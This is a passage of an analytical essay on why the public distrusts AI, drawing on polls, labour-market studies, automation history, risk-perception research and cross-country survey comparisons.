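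Some evidence suggests that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but the evidence that it has reduced total employment is weak. Neither finding contradicts the public's expectations, because the polls were about the next 10 or 20 years and the data cover less than four.

### New work after automation

Economists typically reply to such fears that when a machine makes something more cheaply, its price usually falls. Customers then buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and either way somebody has to do the extra work. Technology also creates new occupations. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

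Cash machines, a favourite example, reduced the number of tellers a typical American city branch needed from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall substantially until after customers moved to online banking, decades later. The example supports the economists' reply, but also shows that demand may not keep growing for ever.

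*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar case about the future. It estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers (with a range of six million to 16 million) might need to leave declining occupations, and only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining. Around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. McKinsey advises companies on such changes, so it has some interest in presenting them as both large and manageable.

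New jobs can also go to different people from those who lost the old ones. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to American telephone operators, most of them young women, when companies introduced automatic switching between 1920 and 1940. Later groups of young women were about as likely to find work as earlier ones, taking other jobs such as secretarial work. But women who were already operators when their city changed over were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid jobs.

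### Sixty years of slow wages

Workers can wait decades for the benefits of new technology, as they did in industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Real wages then began to catch up, rising by 123% from 1840 to 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. Allen named the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

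Allen argues that factory owners needed so much capital for new machinery that profits took a growing share of income, and that wages could rise with output once there was enough capital. Other historians dispute the size of the pause in wage growth. Gregory Clark's estimates show wages rising considerably more before 1840. War, population growth and expensive food also held down living standards, so machinery was only part of the cause.

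In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on whether it replaces them or makes them more productive. Early textile machines replaced skilled adults, often with children, and many of the adults never found work that paid as well. The Luddites among them could therefore be right to expect a worse future for themselves, even though their great-grandchildren lived better. Frey thinks people today are also likely to resist automation if it leaves them worse off for long.

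Economists who expect AI to create jobs and people who expect it to take them are often talking about different periods. Gallup's 79% were asked about the next ten years. The British example is consistent with losses over ten years followed by large gains, but those gains may come too late to help someone who is now 50.

### Educated workers

Many earlier machines replaced manual or routine clerical work, and parents could often protect their children from this by keeping them in education. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They thought the risk was lower in jobs that required more education. They had estimated only what machines might become able to do, but many people read the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, which did not happen.

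Studies of language models mostly reverse that ranking. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose measure of exposure the ADP study uses, found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed because much of their work involves reading, writing and programming. A degree therefore offers less reassurance than it used to. But exposure doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or help them. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70% of declining employment to be in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs, including office support, retail and transport.

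A deeper objection to the economists' reply is that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that people stayed employed and wages rose after earlier inventions because of "the generality of human capability". A loom could weave but not keep accounts, so a displaced weaver could at least look for other work. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which stayed useful through the railway age but lost most of their work to tractors and lorries.

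Even if AI were better than people at everything, there would still be some work for people, but good wages wouldn't be guaranteed. The usual argument that work would remain is sound. Computing power is limited, so it would pay to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave other work to humans. But if AI could do a job for $2 an hour, few employers would pay a person $20 to do it unless customers wanted a human.

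### Executives who forecast job losses

Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who sell AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The next month Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the following few years. Jim Farley of Ford, which buys AI rather than developing it, said AI would replace half of America's white-collar workers.

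Other executives disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Amodei's forecast soon after he made it, and TechRadar described technology leaders in 2026 as "desperately trying to calm" fears about jobs. Makers of labour-saving machines have long told employers how many workers the machines could replace, but they have less often told the workers. People have some reason to take such forecasts seriously when they come from the head of an AI company.

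These executives know more than most people about what their systems can do, but less about how quickly an insurance company or a hospital will reorganise its work. They can also gain from forecasting large job losses, because investors will pay more for a company whose product might replace millions of workers. Employers have a similar reason to mention AI when they dismiss people. DG Trésor found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that some companies blamed AI for cuts they were making for other reasons.

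The five years in Amodei's forecast end in 2030, so it could still prove right. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations had fallen by about a ninth by June 2026.

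## Which reasons drive opposition, and why do they weigh more against AI?

The reasons people most often give for disliking AI are fraud, privacy, power and jobs, but the reasons they give pollsters may not be what caused their dislike. To test whether worry about deepfakes drives opposition, for example, researchers would have to change how worried people are and see whether their support for AI changed too. Most polls only ask people about each danger on a list.

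### Ranking the risks and benefits

People tend to choose from the answers a survey lists. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five choices, 58% picked it, but only 35% named it when the question had no list. Of the people who answered in their own words, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list.

In October 2026, ABC News and its partners asked Americans what the growth of AI might lead to. The table ranks the harms by how many people saw a "high risk" of each, and the benefits by how many saw a "big chance".

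| Harm | High risk | Benefit | Big chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Easier everyday tasks | 34% |
| Many jobs eliminated | 65% | US dominance in AI | 30% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | More productive people | 20% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | Many new jobs | 13% |
| Human extinction | 33% | | |

About as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance of easier everyday tasks. But some of those who didn't see a big chance of benefits didn't rule them out either. ABC News reports that 38% saw little or no chance of improved productivity, which leaves about four in ten somewhere between that and a big chance.

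The benefits also look weak because none of them is medical. In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area in which more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). People were most negative about privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one.

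The fear that ranks highest in a poll depends partly on which harms the pollster asks about. Hacking came first in ABC's results, which did not include privacy. When Fox News asked about privacy in April, 63% of voters thought AI would hurt it and 13% thought it would help, compared with 56% and 21% for jobs.

Open-ended questions avoid this problem, though the answers are harder to count. In June 2025, Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common answer, given by 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills or relationships, which is not one of the four usual reasons. In the Change Research poll, about one in five people mentioned jobs or the wealth of AI's owners.

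The largest collection of written answers is in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 Americans a day since April 2024, and by the end of May 2026 nearly 6,000 of them had explained their view of AI. A few described their own losses, including a man who said AI had killed his career as a writer. The odds that an answer mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year, so the reasons people give can change quickly.

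### Lost skills and lost control

Some evidence supports the fear that people will forget how to think. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot to practise mathematics with. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

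Experts can lose skills too. In a Polish study, also from 2025, doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed to the drop.

Younger people worry more about dependence on AI. ABC found that 67% of adults under 50 saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. The gap between Democrats (68%) and Republicans (55%) was 13 points on this risk, compared with 30 points on inequality.

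Many people also fear that AI will escape human control. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,519 adults in which 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Outright moral opposition was much less common, with only about a quarter agreeing that creating AI was wrong whatever its benefits and half disagreeing.

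Extinction is the hardest of these fears to interpret. Voters in the poll for Alex Bores's organisation ranked AI last of 13 issues, though someone who truly believed that AI was likely to kill everyone would presumably rank it first. Some of the 33% may have been expressing general alarm, and others may believe in the danger but avoid thinking about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) lists several obstacles to acting on such a fear: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives.

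### Fears that heavy users share

If a fear drives opposition, people who feel it more strongly should generally like AI less. Annenberg's results allow a rough test because they are reported separately for people who had not used AI in the past month and for heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The medical figures come from its February–March survey and the others from June–July.

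| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Negative: non-users | Negative: heavy users | Positive: non-users | Positive: heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 29% | 9% | 29% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 6% | 7% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 57% | 7% | 16% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 49% | 7% | 19% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 31% | 14% | 44% |
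| Medical research | 27% | 10% | 31% | 72% |

Non-users were far more negative than heavy users about AI's overall effect, but they were no more pessimistic about privacy or jobs. The groups differed most in the benefits they expected. Heavy users were three times as likely to expect AI to improve education and more than twice as likely to expect it to help medical research. They seem to have the same fears as other people but also to think they benefit from AI.

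The comparison can't show whether people used AI because they saw its benefits, or came to see them by using it. It also can't show why the whole country is wary, because a fear that everyone shares could lower everyone's opinion equally and leave no difference between groups.

### Beliefs that predict support

The German study *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also found that benefits matter more than risks. Its 1,100 participants rated 71 things AI might do in future, such as driving cars or taking part in warfare. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96% of the differences in how much people valued these uses. Benefit had the larger weight (0.71, compared with −0.50 for risk), and the perceived likelihood of a use made no significant difference. The 96% is so high partly because the analysis compares average scores for each use, which hides most of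 the disagreement between individuals.

Risk seems to matter more when people are asked about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in technology firms or government made no significant difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended heavily on whether people thought existing EU regulation went far enough. But support for regulation is a poor measure of dislike of AI, since people also want rules for aircraft and medicines.

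People who are more willing to take risks also tend to support AI more. Jones asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and scored their support for developing AI from −3 to +3. Each extra point of willingness went with 0.2 points more support, or about two points between the most cautious people and the boldest. By comparison, men scored 0.67 points higher than women, and people who thought most others could be trusted scored 0.22 points higher than those who didn't. Men tend to describe themselves as more willing to take risks, which may explain some of the gap between men and women. Jones recruited from an opt-in panel, so these relationships deserve more weight than his averages.

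Party is a less stable predictor. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that conservatives were warier of AI than liberals when it made important decisions. In Jones's data, Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their party is in charge. If so, American opinion could reverse again after a change of government.

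### What changes people's minds

Experiments give better evidence about what drives opposition, because researchers randomly assign what people read. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines warning of an AI catastrophe, others read about present harms such as discrimination, and others read about AI's benefits. According to DIZH, a Zurich research network, people worried more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading warnings of catastrophe. Those warnings made them more worried about catastrophe without reducing their other concerns.

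Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on more than 1,000 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Some of the researchers work for a foundation that wants the public to take AI risks more seriously, so they had reason to find out which messages work, but no obvious motive to favour this result.

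Both studies measured reactions soon after people had read a message, so neither shows how years of headlines affect someone's overall opinion of AI. Even if a message creates no new opponents, it can spur people who already oppose AI to act.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking why people fear some dangers far more than their death tolls would suggest. In an early study described in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and rated each on nine characteristics, such as how new it was and whether exposure to it was voluntary. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to a few underlying dimensions.

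The most important dimension is dread. People dread dangers they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfairly shared, especially those that threaten future generations. The other main dimension is unfamiliarity, which is high when a danger is new, hard to observe, slow to appear or poorly understood by science. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarised a decade of this research, which found that dread predicted better than unfamiliarity how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

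Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than the members' did. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities* points out that cars kill far more people than nuclear accidents do, but drivers feel in control and get an obvious benefit every day.

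The table places the three technologies on both dimensions. The positions of AI and the internet are estimates, because Slovic's original ratings predate modern chatbots and the web.

| Technology | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| Early internet | Low: people feared fraud and pornography, but could log off | Moderate: new to most users, though harm was often visible |
| Nuclear power | Very high: an accident could cause cancer across a region | High: radiation is invisible and cancer can take decades |
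| AI | Moderate for everyday uses, very high for loss of control | Mixed: half of adults use chatbots, but experts disagree about the dangers |

AI is unusual because people encounter it both as a convenience and as a possible catastrophe. A poll reported by CBS News in June 2026 found that Americans were comfortable with AI doing dull or impersonal tasks, such as proofreading. They were much less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, managing their money or driving their taxi. This fits the theory, but people also have good reason to be more cautious when a mistake could hurt them.

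A frightening name can add to dread. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people choosing between sources of electricity chose more nuclear power when they saw figures for its risks without its name. "Artificial intelligence" may have a similar effect on people who grew up with films about murderous computers, although the name probably attracts others.

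People can dread a technology and still be right about its risks. When experts on nuclear power rated its risk lower than the public did, they could point to decades of operating records. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts also saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. But they have no comparable record for systems more capable than today's, and many of them earn their living from AI.

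### How distrust affects both sides

Few people can check whether an AI model is safe, so they judge the people who control it. Someone who distrusts a company may expect it to hide faults, which makes the product seem riskier, and to keep the profits, which makes the benefits seem smaller. In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people's trust in the authorities was most closely linked to how risky they thought a hazard was when they knew little about it.

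Perceived risk and benefit also affect each other. People who think a technology is risky usually think it is less useful too, even though some very useful technologies are dangerous. In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues told people that nuclear power had large benefits and said nothing about its risks. People then tended to rate the risks lower. The researchers concluded that people often base both judgements on a general feeling about the technology. If so, a person who dislikes an AI company's chief executive may find its chatbot both more dangerous and less helpful.

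Americans see both good and bad motives in AI companies. In May 2026, 78% told CBS News (2026) that the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. About two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and these people were especially likely to expect job losses.

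Either attitude could cause the other, since someone who expects to lose a job has a reason to distrust the government. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no clear link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Distrust probably explains why people expect harm better than it explains what they want governments to do about it.

### How alarm spreads

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm. In their account, most people learn about a hazard from journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, who choose which facts to pass on and how to describe them. Each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then act on what they hear, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law. Those reactions also become news and can spread distrust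 to whole industries.

A Dutch scare followed this pattern. In 2016 a television programme reported that rubber granules made from old tyres, used on artificial football pitches, might cause cancer. *Public Perceptions of Contentious Risk* notes that the programme described the danger in terms associated with dread and unfamiliarity. Many clubs stopped using their pitches. Two months later the country's public health institute reported that the risk was practically negligible.

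AI had a similar burst of coverage in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic after four months and said that AI threatened humanity's existence. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. But nobody yet knows whether the danger they described is exaggerated, so it is too early to group this episode with the football pitches.

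Eom and colleagues found that people who paid attention to news about the ethics and politics of new technologies were more likely to support AI research and its funding. These people may simply be better educated, as graduates were also more supportive, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the press has frightened its readers into opposing AI.

### Why the internet had an easier start

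Disappointment with social media is one of at least four explanations for why the public has been less welcoming to AI than it was to the internet. Jeffrey Cole, who studies the effects of digital technology at USC Annenberg, recalls that the audience at the South by Southwest festival in Texas cheered Twitter in 2007. In 2024 an audience there booed speakers who praised AI. He says the early hopes for the internet came true, but with more problems than anyone had expected. People who lived through that have reason to discount new promises. This explains why opinion of AI started low better than it explains the recent decline, because social media companies were already unpopular in 2021, when fewer Americans were worried about AI.

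A second explanation is that AI's own developers warn about it, which makers of earlier technologies seldom did. Thomas Edison warned that electricity could kill, but he was talking about the alternating current his rivals sold. Warnings from insiders can be more believable because they seem to go against the speaker's interests. They also give people reason to think a company is knowingly building something dangerous, which can damage trust even among those who doubt the warning. When other executives reject the warnings, as the heads of hardware companies have done, the public sees that even the experts disagree.

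The third reason is that people often get AI without asking for it. In TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025), the historian Kate Flach argues that companies sold the internet to households as a source of leisure and knowledge, while they sell AI largely to employers. Early coverage of the internet was full of stories about fraud and pornography, but companies had to win over customers who could refuse it, whereas workers often can't refuse a tool their employer has chosen. Consumers also buy AI, however, and Flach notes that they provided 75% of OpenAI's revenue at one point.

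Research on risk gives this explanation some support. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. But Slovic and colleagues later found that much of this difference arose because involuntary risks also tend to be catastrophic and hard to control. And Americans in the 1970s welcomed computers despite the lack of choice. This lack probably increases opposition most when people also see little benefit.

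The fourth explanation, and the one with the best evidence, is that AI's benefits are small or private. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of respondents rated AI as highly risky for society, but only 26% rated it as highly beneficial. For themselves, 24% rated it as highly risky and 25% as highly beneficial. People therefore do not see AI's benefits as going only to themselves, but they do expect other people to bear extra risks without extra benefits.

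Many also think companies will gain most from AI. In a December 2025 poll for an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology firms, 49% said these firms benefited most from the president's AI policies, and 7% said ordinary consumers and families did (Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026)). The question was about policy, so the result is weaker evidence of what people think about AI products. The popularity of AI in medical research is stronger evidence, because it shows that people can approve of a use of AI when they see a large, widely shared benefit.

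### Did "doomers" cause the hostility?

Some people in the industry blame the hostility on "doomers", their name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes executives who think more cheerful messages could win the public over.

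Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story of human extinction on the public. Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about a product's terrible power also advertises that power. Bode (2026) complains in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that doomsday coverage hides the failure of American regulators. The Zurich experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make people forget about other harms.

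The jump in concern that Pew recorded between December 2022 and August 2023 fits the complaint about doomers, but it fits the arrival of ChatGPT equally well. In those months, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

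Later events fit the complaint less well. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years after 2023, although the warnings continued. In Jones's daily survey, support rose until 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and then fell more than twice as fast as it had risen. No major extinction warning explains the reversal. Shopify and Duolingo announced that month that they would put AI first in how they worked and hired. Those announcements are closer than extinction to what most people fear, but two company memos are unlikely to have turned national opinion.

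Gallup recorded the decline before the wave of doomsday coverage in September 2026. That coverage seems to have made little immediate difference to views about AI's pace. In the AP-NORC poll from late that month, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, the share who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same as in Pew Research Center's February survey. Pew's October survey found more concern about the pace, so the coverage may have had some effect by then.

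People's fears also count against the complaint. In ABC's poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, and twice as many saw a high risk of mass job losses. Since 57% called AI bad for society, at least two fifths of these critics did not see a high risk of extinction and must have had other reasons for their view.

Doomsday warnings have probably made people more afraid of losing control of AI and may have hardened some opinions. But forecasts of job losses are closer to what the public fears most, and many of those forecasts came from the heads of companies that make or buy AI.

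## Why are people in some countries less hostile to AI?

Americans are more worried about AI than South Koreans are, even though people in both countries can use much the same chatbots. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. This suggests that the technology alone doesn't cause hostility. Comparisons between countries are an imperfect test of this, because people in China, for example, mostly use Chinese models, and employers in different countries use AI for different purposes.

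### Worry varies more than enthusiasm

These figures come from a Pew survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew phoned people in most of the richer countries and interviewed them face to face in ten others, including India and Indonesia, so people without internet access could take part.

The table also includes a measure of trust from an online survey by the pollster Ipsos. The measure appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by a Stanford University institute.

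| Country, 2025 | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Heard "a lot" about AI | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% | 39% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% | 42% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 65% |
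| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 46% |

South Koreans were less worried than Americans, but most were not enthusiastic either, since 61% chose the middle option between mainly concerned and mainly excited. Across the 25 countries, the share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% to 50%. The share who were mainly excited varied less, from 9% to a high of 29% in Israel.

India's 19% should be read with care because the three answers add up to only 74%. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 51% of Americans, so missing answers explain only a small part of the gap. Indian opinion may also be changing quickly. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country.

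### Opinion in China

Pew did not include China, so most of the evidence on China comes from online surveys. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of people in China agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. In the 2025 Trust Barometer, a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Ipsos's 2025 results, published by Stanford HAI, show that 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries surveyed.

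Gallup found a similar pattern in the 2019 World Risk Poll, for which it interviewed about 154,000 people in 142 countries by phone or face to face rather than online. Only 9% of people in China thought AI would mostly do harm over the next 20 years, compared with 47% of North Americans.

Some Chinese respondents may not have answered freely. In experiments published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues found that over 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when people could hide their answer by saying only how many statements on a list they agreed with. AI is a safer subject than the party, but the government promotes AI heavily, so some critics may keep quiet. Even if Ipsos's 83% were 40 points too high, people in China would still be slightly more positive about AI than Americans.

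### Who answers online surveys

In 2025 Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, most of them through online panels. In poorer countries, these panels overrepresent people who live in cities, are well educated and are often online, so Ipsos tells readers to treat its samples there as representing the more "connected" part of the population. The survey may therefore overstate enthusiasm for AI in these countries, because Poushter and colleagues found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

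Results from Indonesia show how much the type of survey may matter. In 2024, 80% of Ipsos's Indonesian respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, 41 points more than in the United States. In Pew's face-to-face survey, only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited about AI, four points more than in the United States, and 43% had heard nothing about it. The share who were mainly concerned was still 18 points lower than in the United States. The two surveys asked different questions, but Ipsos also missed rural and offline Indonesians, which probably explains part of the gap between the results.

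The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But Stanford HAI points out that estimates for whole populations show higher AI use in richer countries. The Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated.

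The Melbourne researchers report that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. This only partly corrects for unrepresentative samples, because Nigerian graduates who join online panels may still differ from those who don't.

The wording of Ipsos's questions could also exaggerate the differences. Ipsos asks whether people agree with statements such as "products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited". In a 2006 study of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that the tendency to agree with survey statements varied considerably between countries.

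### Two surveys of 37 countries

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries, with different headlines. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism outweighed concern. In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The headline of Pew's report, by Lippert, was that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth.

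Both can be right, because people can like AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Pew's 2025 results on how people feel about AI are harder to reconcile with Gallup's, because Pew found more people concerned than excited in nearly every country. As in the American polls, the middle option may partly explain the difference. In Pew's survey, 42% of people in the typical country chose it.

Pew found worry about AI especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup likewise found high levels in the West. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). GZERO Media (2026) reported that a June poll by the research firm Public First also pointed to a growing gap between countries.

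### Are richer countries more worried?

Online surveys suggest a strong link between lower national income and optimism about AI. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares Ipsos results with income per person, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in most rich countries were warier, but people in Singapore, which is also rich, were optimistic.

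Online panels are least representative in poorer countries, so they may overstate the link between national income and hostility to AI. As a check, Pew's 2025 figures show that 36% of people in the typical high-income country were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% in the typical middle-income country. About 16% were mainly excited in both groups. A larger share of people in poorer countries gave no answer, which could explain some of the five-point difference in concern.

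There are also many exceptions. In Brazil, 48% of people were mainly concerned, about the same share as in the United States. In the World Risk Poll, Latin Americans were about as likely as North Americans to expect AI to do mostly harm. South Korea, Japan and Israel are rich, but people there are less worried than people in most countries.

Region predicts the results at least as well as income does. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) found that majorities in most of the Asian places it surveyed considered AI good for society. ChatGPT appeared two years later, so the difference between Asia and the West can't have begun as a reaction to chatbots.

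### Awareness and the kind of work people do

The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. The study gives three possible reasons but did not test them. Poorer countries may hope to use AI to modernise quickly and make up for a shortage of skills. People in richer countries may know more about the dangers. And generative AI mainly automates service work, which is more common in rich economies.

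Pew's survey casts doubt on the idea that awareness of AI causes worry. People in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and income per person (1 would be a perfect match). But within countries, the people who had heard the most tended to be young, educated and frequently online, and these groups were generally less worried. Japanese people had heard more about AI than Americans but were far less concerned.

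People may be more hostile to AI in countries where it could do more of their work, but South Korea, for example, has many office workers and little hostility. Hostility may depend more on how workers expect employers to use AI. In Ipsos results published by Stanford HAI, 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in India, Japan and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated.

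### Trust in government and regulation

In Ipsos's survey, Americans trusted their government to regulate AI less than people in any other country did. Pew's results also seem to support trust as an explanation for the differences between countries. Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and Americans and Greeks were much more worried about AI than Indians were. People who were enthusiastic about AI were also generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

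Across more countries, though, the relationship between trust and concern is weak. Ipsos measured trust and Pew measured concern in the same 21 countries, and the correlation between the two is only about −0.2, where −1 would mean that concern falls steadily as trust rises. With so few countries, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Japan and the United States had almost the same level of trust, but 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans.

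The figures for trust may also be poor evidence about regulation. At least four in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate AI but did not say they had heard anything about AI. They were presumably expressing confidence in their government as a whole. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI, and much of that gap is probably due to which party was in power.

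The best statistical evidence that trust in institutions matters is about individuals. In 2023 Nicole Gillespie, who also led the Melbourne study, and her colleagues analysed answers from about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Confidence in institutions and legal safeguards was a stronger predictor of trust in AI than knowledge, perceived risks or expected benefits. But this included confidence in the organisations that develop and govern AI, which is close to trust in AI itself. The result also doesn't show that trust explains why people in one country are more worried than people in another.

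Distrust of business could matter as well. On average across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, 48% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, while 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

### Expected gains and economic growth

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those most convinced that it would help their economies. This fits the American evidence that AI's supporters and critics differ more in the benefits they expect than in what they fear. But this is a correlation, and a general liking for AI could explain both the excitement and the economic optimism.

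People may also be more hopeful about AI if they have seen living standards rise quickly, because they associate new technology with a better life. China, India and South Korea fit this idea. So does Italy, where incomes have barely grown since 2000 and half of adults were mainly concerned about AI. But Japan has grown slowly for decades and has little hostility to AI, while Poland has grown fast since the 1990s and was slightly more worried than the typical country. None of these surveys tested the idea.

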